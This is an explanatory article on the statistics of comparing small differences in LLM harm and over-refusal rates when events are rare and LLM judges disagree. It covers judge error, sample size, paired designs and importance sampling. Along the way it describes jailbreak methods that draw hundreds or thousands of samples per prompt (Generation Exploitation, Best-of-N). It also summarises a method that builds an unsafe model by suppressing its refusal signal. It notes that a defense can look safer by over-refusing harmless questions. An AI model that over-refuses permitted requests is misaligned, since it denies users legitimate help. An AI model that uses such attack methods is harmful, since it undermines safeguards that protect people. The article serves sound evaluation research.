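# Comparing small differences in harm and refusal rates when events are rare and LLM judges disagree

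## What is compared, and why a small difference can mislead

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give help that their developers want them to withhold, such as instructions for a weapon or a script for a fraud. Developers respond with defenses, which are any measures meant to make a model safer, such as extra training, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation). To learn whether one defense works better than another, evaluators test both and compare two percentages. With recent models, both percentages are often small and differ by one percentage point or less, so the comparison can depend on a few outputs.

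### From prompts to a rate

A test starts with a set of prompts. Public sets are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives their usual size as 100 to 500 harmful prompts and lists papers that used only 40 or 50. The defended model answers each prompt. A judge, which is either a language model or a classifier trained for the purpose, then reads the prompt and the answer and assigns one of two labels. An event is an answer of the kind the test counts, and a flag is the judge's verdict that an answer is an event. The measured rate is the number of flags divided by the number of answers.

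For harmful requests, the event is a harmful answer, and the harm rate is the share of outputs that are truly harmful under a stated rule. When the prompts are attacks, meaning requests reworded or padded to get past the model's safety training, papers call the measured share the attack success rate. For harmless requests, the event is a refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of those requests that the system refuses. Good test prompts for over-refusal sound dangerous but are plainly harmless. Beyer and colleagues give the example "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" They want evaluators to report both rates together, which makes sense because a model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero.

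A harm rate depends on the stated rule for what counts as harmful. The people who labelled outputs for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, used a five-point scale and counted everything from partial compliance upward as harmful, including malicious code that would not run. A rule that required working code could give a lower harm rate on the same outputs.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a judge applies the rule. Sensitivity is the share of true events that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Suppose that 5 of 500 outputs are harmful, and that the judge flags 4 of them along with 5 of the 495 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is about 99%, but five of its nine flags are wrong. When events are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce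 more false flags than true ones, because most outputs are harmless.

People nevertheless draw conclusions from very small gaps. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* compares harmless response rates (one minus the measured harm rate) of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and concludes that the newer model "more reliably refuses" harmful requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the harmless response rates of five models tested without a system prompt range from 96.34% to 97.46%, and the table marks the best and second best. Their over-refusal rates range from 0.01% to 0.59%. Outside readers also draw conclusions from small gaps. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls a refusal rate of 0.23% "importantly worse"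 than an earlier model's 0.05%.

### The 500-prompt comparison

In a hypothetical test, evaluators run defenses A and B on the same 500 harmful prompts, take one output per prompt from each, and give all 1,000 outputs to one judge. The judge flags 11 of A's outputs (2.2%) and 3 of B's (0.6%).

| | B flagged | B not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| A not flagged | 1 | 488 | 489 |
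| Total | 3 | 497 | 500 |

Running every defense on the same prompts is a paired design, so the defenses can be compared prompt by prompt. The judge flags neither output on 488 of the 500 prompts and both outputs on two, so these 490 prompts don't show which defense is safer. The whole difference comes from the other ten, called discordant pairs, where the judge flags only one defense's output. It flags A's output on nine of them and B's on one.

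Four of the 1,000 verdicts are disputed. A disputed case is an output whose label changes between repeated calls to the judge, between judges or between human readers. Three are among the nine flags that only A received. The fourth is an output from B that the judge labeled safe, on a prompt where it also labeled A's output safe. Reversing these four verdicts, just 0.4% of the total, would leave A with 8 events and B with 4, and would shrink the gap from 1.6 points to 0.8.

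### Three sources of doubt

Defense B may look safer in the table only because of chance in the sampling of prompts and outputs, random variation in the judge's verdicts, or systematic errors by the judge.

The 500 prompts are a sample of the many that users and attackers might send. The outputs are also a sample, because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. When events are rare, their counts vary a lot relative to their size. A count of 3 has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so if the evaluators tested an unchanged B again on 500 new prompts, one flag or five would not be surprising.

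How much the sampling of prompts matters depends on the claim. In its February 2026 guidance, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and says the two need different ways of estimating uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty in the prompts doesn't affect a claim about these 500 prompts alone, but most claims about safety cover a wider range of prompts.

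Verdicts can vary by chance because a language-model judge may also pick its words partly at random. This hardly affects verdicts on clear refusals, but it can change those on borderline outputs, which are few. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that judges rated about 94% of them safe, with the variation concentrated in the other 6%. A borderline group of 6% is small in a test where half the outputs are harmful, but in the 500-prompt comparison, where the judge flags 1.4% of all outputs, even a much smaller borderline group can be as large as the group of flagged outputs.

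Systematic judge error is a mistake that recurs on every call. For example, a judge may consistently treat long answers about drugs as harmful, or miss harm written in a polite tone. Consistent verdicts can therefore be wrong. Repeating calls also does not fully measure how unreliable a judge is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a call with unchanged instructions captures only the randomness of the judge's own output. Rewording the instructions might change the verdicts, and repeated calls with a single wording would not reveal this.

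Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than one might hope. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges with human labels, drawn from a collection of 6,642 labelled outputs. On some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the people. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. However, the researchers had people label only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged, which removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The result therefore describes how judges perform on hard cases produced by attacks on four open models. A judge's accuracy over a whole test would look better, but when events are rare, the hard cases decide the comparison.

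More data helps against chance. The standard deviation of a measured rate p on n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), and if the judge gives each output a fresh verdict, the formula covers chance in the verdicts as well. For A's 2.2% it comes to 0.66 points with 500 prompts and 0.07 points with 50,000. (Only the scatter shrinks. If a judge's random slips turn more harmless outputs into flags than harmful ones into passes, the surplus does not cancel, and it belongs with the systematic error.)

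Now suppose that A's refusals tend to restate the request at length, and that the judge misclassifies one in a hundred of them as compliance but never misclassifies B's shorter refusals. A then gets about 5 false flags on 500 prompts and about 500 on 50,000, an excess of one percentage point in both cases. The larger test narrows the margin of error around the gap between A and B, but part or all of that gap still comes from the judge's errors.

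Messing's figures show the same thing in real data. In the AILuminate analysis, which used three judges, differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, while noise from repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. Adding test items does not reduce the judges' share. Averaging over more judges does, but it does not remove errors common to all of them. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, Messing found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the right value less often as the data grew. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance to constant differences between judges, but on a test of general conversation rather than safety.

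Claude Opus 5 has a harmless response rate of 96.34% and Claude Opus 4.8 has one of 97.46%, each with a stated margin of under 0.2 points. If the margins reflect the number of prompts, as they usually do, the 1.12-point gap is unlikely to be due to which prompts were sampled. But the judge could be harsher on the newer model's longer answers, and the margins can't rule that out. Reading the outputs gives better evidence on that point. Anthropic had policy experts review transcripts, and it attributes the gap mainly to answers on illegal substances and disordered eating that occasionally gave too much practical detail.

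### Comparable quantities, and the number of attempts

Two rates that measure different things can't be meaningfully compared, even with unlimited prompts and a faultless judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a measured attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a certain population of harmful requests, a rule for success and the conditions under which the attacker works. They argue that two such rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities ("conceptual coherence") and each rate is a valid measurement of its probability. They draw a parallel with medical trials, where a new treatment's two-year survival rate could not be shown to be an improvement by comparing it with the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

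Safety papers do make comparisons of this kind. The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested two attacks on the older open model Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for an established attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Generation Exploitation varied how the model picks its words, drawing 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per prompt. A scoring model then chose the most promising answer for the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient got only one answer per prompt, so in effect the 89% measured success on any of 392 samples and the 31% measured success on a single sample.

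If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K samples is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on only 1% of samples will therefore show a 98% success rate when K is 392 and a single success is enough to count.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much of the advantage came from the number of tries. On the Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful prompts without any attack. At a very random setting, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once in 50 tries. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries. That study used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly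 comparable, but they suggest that the attack itself added little.

When rates are small, a much smaller imbalance in the number of attempts is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one defense gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every prompt, and another does so 0.5% of the time. If evaluators try the weaker defense once per prompt and the stronger one three times, and count a prompt as a failure when any attempt produces a harmful answer, they will measure failure rates of about 1% and 1.5% and wrongly conclude that the weaker defense is safer.

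Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to err, as Beyer and colleagues warn. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, independently each time. A defense that never produced a harmful answer would then show an attack success rate of 32% over 392 attempts per prompt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a real example involving Best-of-N, an attack that may draw up to 10,000 answers to variations of one prompt. Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate in one comparison of attacks, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for false flags.

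The two rates in the 500-prompt comparison are comparable because the evaluators used the same prompts, rule and judge for both defenses, with one output per prompt. Rates from different documents are seldom this comparable. Even within one company, the test changes over time. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 card that earlier models' results differ from those in previous cards because of routine updates to the evaluation.

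Even when a comparison uses matching prompts, those prompts may not validly measure harm. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 prompts, they found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be plainly acceptable. On prompts like these, a defense can lower its measured harm rate by refusing questions it should answer.

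## How many test prompts a rare event needs

Suppose that the prompts measure what they should and that the judge never makes a mistake. Chance in the sampling of prompts and outputs can still hide a real difference between two defenses, or produce a gap between defenses that are equally safe. How often this happens depends largely on the number of prompts, and evaluators can work out the number they need before they run the test. (If the judge makes mistakes, they usually need more.)

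### The formula and the planning case

Evaluators first decide what error rates they will accept. The significance level is the chance of finding a difference between two equally safe defenses, and is usually set at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size if it exists, and is usually set at 80%. A two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction, which makes sense when either defense could be worse.

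If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, and each defense gets its own prompts, the number of prompts per defense is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A measured gap is significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, 80% of measured gaps will be significant. The square bracket contains the variance of one output from each defense. The denominator is the squared gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts needed if the variance stays the same.

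In the planning case, the true harm rate is 1% for defense A and 0.5% for defense B. The variances are 0.0099 and 0.004975, for a total of 0.014875. Dividing by the squared gap, 0.000025, gives 595, and multiplying by the squared constant, about 7.85, gives roughly 4,670 prompts per defense, or 9,340 in all. A test of that size should produce about 47 harmful outputs from A and 23 from B.

| True harm rates | Prompts per defense | Expected harmful outputs |
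|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 43 and 22 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,315 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,050 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 470,900 | 47 and 24 |

The last column barely changes. To detect a halving, evaluators need about 70 harmful outputs in total, however rare those outputs are, so if the rates are ten times lower, the test must be ten times larger. As a rule of thumb, detecting that a defense has halved a small rate p takes about 47/p prompts per defense.

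A given gap in percentage points is easier to detect when events are rare, even though a given proportional improvement is harder to detect. Telling 10% from 9.5% would take about 55,000 prompts per defense, because the counts vary far more when events are common. This helps little when testing a strong defense, since a rate of 1% can't fall by more than one point.

The same formula works for over-refusal. The LessWrong commentary on Claude Opus 4.5 compared refusal rates of 0.23% and 0.05%. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 6,800 harmless prompts per model.

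Public test sets for over-refusal are much smaller. The widely used XSTest has 250 harmless prompts. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a published chart that OpenAI's o1 handled 232 of them correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222, which implies refusal rates of 7.2% and 11.2%. Even this four-point gap has a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. If the measured rates were the true ones, a new test would need about 816 prompts per model to detect the gap. Beyer and colleagues point out that enlarging an over-refusal test takes relatively little computation, because each prompt needs only one output, while an attack can take thousands of computations per prompt.

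### What existing test suites can detect

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. None reached 80%. Power was 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts), 22.6% for AdvBench (520), and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). At a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts to reach 80%.

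These figures come from one-sided tests, which detect only improvements and so need fewer prompts (3,679 per defense instead of 4,670). With a two-sided test, the formula gives about 13%, 15% and 47% for the same three suites.

Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring how often any model gives harmful answers, and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". The rates are the same for every suite, so the suites differ in the calculation only by their number of prompts, even though XSTest, another of the eight, measures over-refusal and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The simulation also treats the two models' results as independent, although evaluators normally give both models the same prompts, which can raise the power. The percentages therefore describe what a test of a certain size could detect under stated assumptions. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs,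 a security company's lab, but the paper defends public benchmarks as well as criticising them.

The defense rests on the difference between comparing two models and putting a limit on one model's harm rate. A test that is too small for a comparison can still show that a single model's rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful output in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model with no harmful outputs on 520 prompts therefore has a harm rate of at most 0.57%, with 95% confidence. With 2,100 prompts the limit falls to 0.14%. (Both limits are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for 0 of 520 is 0.71%.)

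Kaur also asks how much a clean result should influence someone unsure whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. On 520 prompts, a clean result is almost 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Exactly one harmful output is still nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would usually produce about five. But between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

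The argument is sound for one model, but it doesn't help to rank two. If models A and B both produce no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, they have the same upper limit, and either could be safer. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so, as Kaur notes, a clean benchmark result puts no limit on harm in ordinary use unless evaluators have reason to think the two kinds of prompts are alike.

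### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

A small test usually misses a real difference. When it does find one, the measured gap is usually larger than the true gap, because only a large gap can reach significance with so few events.

With only 500 separate prompts per defense, the planning case would produce an average of 5 harmful outputs for A and 2.5 for B. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two defenses were equally safe. With five harmful outputs in total, the probability that all of them come from the same defense is about 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, so 5 to 0 is not significant. With six, it is about 3%. The smallest significant gap is therefore 6 to 0, or 1.2 percentage points, when the true gap is 0.5. If B has one harmful output, A needs at least eight, and the gap grows to 1.4 points.

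Under these conditions, the test finds B significantly safer only about 7% of the time. (The sample-size formula gives 15%, but its approximation is poor with so few events.) The average gap in those significant results is about 1.5 points, three times the true gap. With 4,670 prompts per defense, a gap of 0.35 points is enough for significance, and the average significant gap is about 0.56 points.

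Even if B never gave a harmful answer, a test with 500 prompts would usually fail to detect the difference. A would have to give at least six harmful answers for the result to be significant, and a defense with a true rate of 1% gives that many in only 38% of tests of this size.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found signs of the same problem in research on language processing. They distinguish errors of magnitude, where a significant result exaggerates the true effect, from errors of sign, where it has the wrong direction. In the planning case with 500 prompts, fewer than one in a hundred significant results wrongly favors A, but every significant result favoring B exaggerates the true difference. Publishing only significant findings makes the distortion worse.

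SST-2, one of the benchmarks they examined, resembles a safety test because errors were already rare. It has 1,821 test sentences, and the best system at the time classified 97.2% of them correctly. They estimated that a new system would have to improve on this by about one percentage point for the test to have 80% power. The papers that claimed a new best result reported an average improvement of 0.57 percentage points.

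If evaluators plan a follow-up around the gap from a small test that happened to be significant, that gap will probably be too large, and the follow-up will have too few prompts to confirm it. It's safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

### How pairing helps

When both defenses answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which they disagree, called discordant pairs, show which is safer. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, gives the smallest gap that the test can detect with 80% power as about 2.8 × √(d/n), where n is the number of prompts and d is the share that are discordant. The test can therefore detect a smaller gap between systems that seldom disagree. In the 500-prompt comparison, 2% of the pairs were discordant. A new test with the same n and d could reliably detect a gap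 of about 1.8 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points measured.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the sample-size formula for paired comparisons, which replaces the bracketed term in the unpaired formula with the variance of the prompt-by-prompt difference. When each output is either harmful or not, this variance is the share of prompts on which exactly one defense fails, minus the square of the difference in harm rates. The number of prompts needed in the planning case therefore depends on how much the defenses' failures overlap.

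| Where B fails | Discordant pairs | Prompts, each given to both |
|---|---|---|
| Only where A also fails | 0.5% | about 1,600 |
| Half the time where A also fails | 1.0% | about 3,100 |
| Independently of A | 1.49% | about 4,670 |
| Never where A fails | 1.5% | about 4,700 |

If B fails only where A fails, every discordant pair favors B, and about eight such pairs are enough. If their failures never coincide, the test needs roughly 47 pairs that favor B and 24 that favor A. In that case, pairing is no more precise than using separate prompts for each defense, but evaluators need only half as many prompts because each one tests both defenses.

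On tests of general ability, pairing tends to help a lot because the same questions are hard for most models. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The benefit is less certain for rare harms. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), seven models gave 1,535 harmful responses in 41,944 prompt-response pairs, or 3.7%. There were 509 prompts on which at least one model failed, but only a few models failed on most of these, and all seven failed on only 18.

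Models with a common origin shared more failures. On 43 prompts, all three models from Google's Gemma family failed and none of the other four did. The Gemma models had an average harm rate of 5.55%, so if their failures were independent, all three would fail together on about one of the roughly 6,000 prompts. Two defenses built on the same model probably share failures in the same way, so the planning case would need somewhere between 1,600 and 4,700 prompts.

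Evaluators can sometimes guarantee the overlap. Suppose B is A plus a filter that blocks some outputs. If they run the filter on the outputs A already produced, B can fail only where A failed, and the lower figure applies. If they generate fresh outputs for B instead, random variation between runs removes some of this advantage.

If the overlap is unknown, a small pilot test can suggest a range, and a simulation can show how each value affects the chance of detecting the difference. In the procedure Card and colleagues describe, researchers assume the two rates and the share of prompts on which the systems agree, generate thousands of artificial sets of results, run the planned significance test on each set, and count how often the test detects the difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a simulation of this kind. Simulation also avoids the formula's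 weakness with very small counts if it uses the same exact test as the final analysis.

### Repeated outputs and related prompts

Good prompts are scarce, so evaluators often draw several outputs from each one. Ten outputs from each of 500 prompts look like 5,000 observations, but they may contain much less information than single outputs from 5,000 prompts. Outputs from the same prompt tend to be alike, and statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

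design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two outputs from the same prompt are than two from different prompts. The effective sample size is the total number of outputs divided by the design effect.

Two models with a 1% harm rate show how much ρ can vary. The first gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every prompt. Its ρ is zero and the design effect is 1, so 5,000 outputs from 500 prompts are as informative as one output from each of 5,000 prompts. The second is safe on 98% of prompts and gives a harmful answer half the time on the remaining 2%. Its ρ is about 0.5, so with ten outputs per prompt the design effect is about 5.5, and the 5,000 outputs give an effective sample size of about 900. Drawing more outputs per prompt soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't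 exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is about 1,000 here.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds the same idea into a sample-size formula for paired tests:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / (p₁ − p₂)²

K_A and K_B are the numbers of outputs per prompt from each defense. The σ² terms come from variance between outputs to the same prompt, and they shrink as each prompt is repeated. The remaining term, ω², measures how much the true difference between the defenses varies from prompt to prompt, and only more prompts can reduce its effect. Miller gives an example with 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, where going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition helps less when the same few prompts cause nearly all the harm, because there is less randomness to average out than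 in Miller's example.

Measured values of ρ cover almost the whole range. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit program code, reports design effects between 2.4 and 12.4 for paired differences, with 13 runs per task. Those 13 runs were equivalent to about five independent runs at the lower value and barely more than one at the higher. Guessing ρ can therefore make the estimated number of independent runs wrong by a factor of five, so it is better to estimate ρ from a pilot with several outputs per prompt.

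Safety researchers don't always allow for the correlation. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to carry them out with software tools, reports that about 252 runs per condition were enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 points. The runs came in groups of three with the same scenario and settings, but the significance test treated them as independent. The researchers then repeated the analysis 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen run per group, which left about 84 per condition. Of the 16 comparisons that had been significant, 13 remained significant every time. The other three had the smallest effects, and small effects are the kind researchers need to detect when they compare two strong defenses.

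Evaluators should also avoid reducing repeated outputs to a majority vote when harm is rare. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared labels from a few outputs with the majority label from 20 outputs to the same prompt, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B. One output matched the majority 92.5% of the time and three matched it 95% of the time, so the study recommends at least three per prompt. However, the majority label reflects only how a model usually responds to a prompt. If a model gave a harmful answer to every prompt one time in ten, the majority would almost always be harmless and the measured harm rate would be close to zero, while averaging the labels would give a rate of about 10%.

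Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, creates a similar problem. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise in the outputs because it changes the model's behavior. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely next word, so a harmful answer that normally appears once in a hundred runs may never appear.

Different prompts can also be too alike to count as separate observations. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template or reword one request several times. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of just 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, so 500 prompts from 20 templates give about as much information as 147 independent prompts. If the planning case used prompts like these, the requirement would rise from 4,670 to about 15,900 prompts per defense. A clean result is also less informative, because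 a test that covers only a few kinds of request can easily miss the kind on which the model fails.

Miller found that accounting for questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Those questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

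An older example shows why a report has to say what it counts. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be between 0.24% (4 of 1,640) and 1.2% (20 of 1,640). The card mentioned that about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are highly correlated. Readers could not calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users because they receive single responses.

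### Importance sampling for very rare outputs

Some harmful outputs are so rare that running a prompt a few hundred times will usually miss them. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 runs, 500 runs have a 95% chance of producing none. Such answers still matter for a system with millions of users.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that many prompts can produce harmful outputs, even when those outputs are rare. They gave five open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any attack. When the models always chose their most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random outputs per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the share rose from 1% to 27%.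 The 74% and 27% are shares of requests with at least one harmful answer, not harm rates per output.

To estimate the actual probability with fewer runs, the researchers used importance sampling, an established method for rare events. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers often, and then correct for having made them more likely. Every harmful output receives a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimate for a prompt c is

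(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

where k is the number of outputs, h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, p is the original model's probability of producing output xᵢ, and q is the unsafe version's.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each occurrence of the answer in the unsafe version's outputs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 of those outputs, about 250 will be this answer. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 runs to produce the answer once.

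The method works well only if the unsafe version resembles the original. If it writes harmful answers in a style the original would never use, their weights are close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few outputs with large weights. Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version by partly suppressing the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. They then brought it closer to the original, either by blending the two models' word probabilities or by having the unsafe version write the opening and the original write the rest. They chose the settings with an automatic search on 10% of the requests.

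The results generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary outputs while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities near one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The comparison is weakest for the rarest outputs, because 10,000 ordinary outputs include too few of them to estimate their probability reliably.

The method has other limits. It requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude. It also relies on a judge to recognise harmful outputs. The researchers tested it on small sets of single-question prompts, using models that don't reason at length before answering, but they describe how to extend it to longer conversations and reasoning models.

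Importance sampling gives a precise harm rate for each prompt in the set, which shrinks the σ² terms in Miller's formula. When defenses are compared, however, it does not reduce the uncertainty about prompts outside the set, which can be large. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to attack, and found that the wording alone could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording, so a test with only the original wording would have given a precise but unrepresentative estimate.

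### Harder prompts

A simpler way to get more events is to choose prompts on which the defenses fail more often. If A fails on 10% of the harder prompts and B on 5%, the requirement drops from 4,670 prompts per defense to 432. Skilled human attackers can cause failures even more often. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur supposes that an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If unsafe models have a harm rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%, a single failed campaign would be as informative as finding no harmful responses to about 4,400 ordinary prompts. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on the answers to earlier ones.

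But the harder test measures the harm rate on a different kind of prompt. A filter that recognises known attack phrases might halve the harm rate on attacks and have no effect on plainly worded requests. That would be a real improvement on hard prompts, but it would not show that the filter halves harm in general.

If evaluators choose hard prompts by keeping only those on which A failed in an earlier test, B will look safer even if the two defenses are equally good overall, because the prompts cover A's weak points and leave out B's. Choosing prompts by how often the undefended model fails on them avoids this bias, though the result still applies only to hard prompts.

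## How to measure a judge's inconsistency

The planning calculations assumed a judge that never makes a mistake. Evaluators can measure how far a real judge falls short of that by running four checks on outputs they have already collected. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in verdict comes from the judging.

| Check | What changes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | Nothing | Chance in the judge's own output |
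| Reword the instructions | The wording, but not the rule | Verdicts that depend on phrasing |
| Swap the judge | The model or classifier | Verdicts that depend on the choice of judge |
| Compare with people | Human readers supply the labels | Errors that recur on every call, including those common to all judges |

Repeating the same call comes first because the other results are hard to interpret without it. If a judge flags an output on half of all calls, its verdict will often change after a rewording even when the rewording didn't cause the change. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes a similar staged test, which drops judges that give wrong verdicts before trying the rest with different prompts. This saves work because there is little point in measuring the consistency of a judge that is usually wrong.

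### Repeating the same call

Each output has a flag probability, which is the share of calls on which the judge would flag it if evaluators repeated the call many times. It is close to zero for a plain refusal and close to 100% for a blatantly harmful answer. If output i has flag probability pᵢ and the calls are independent, the judge's randomness adds this much variance to the number of flags:

variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

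An output that the judge flags 50% of the time adds 0.25 to the variance of the flag count, so four of them add a variance of 1, which is a standard deviation of one flag. Fifty outputs that are each flagged 2% of the time add about the same. The judge rarely flags any particular one of these fifty, but it flags one per run on average, usually a different one each time.

If the judge has a 50% chance of flagging each of the four disputed outputs in the 500-prompt comparison, and its other verdicts never change, A's count would average 9.5 and B's 3.5. The average gap would be 6 events, or 1.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of one event. The measured gap of 8 events is the largest possible and would occur in only one run in 16. Averaging ten verdicts per output would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.3 events.

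Evaluators need to repeat the calls on unflagged outputs too. If they recheck only flagged outputs, they can only remove events from the count, and they would miss the disputed output from B, which the judge labeled safe the first time. A few calls per output are also not enough to find every unstable verdict. An output with a flag probability of 10% gets five identical verdicts 59% of the time and ten identical verdicts 35% of the time.

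Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this kind of variation in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge picked the better answer in each of the same 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because a few pairs accounted for most of the minority verdicts. Each judge had eight pairs on which more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority.

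These figures probably overstate chance variation in an ordinary test. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, so a judge that favored whichever answer came first would also look inconsistent. The judges were also rating general quality, where few cases are as clear as a plain refusal.

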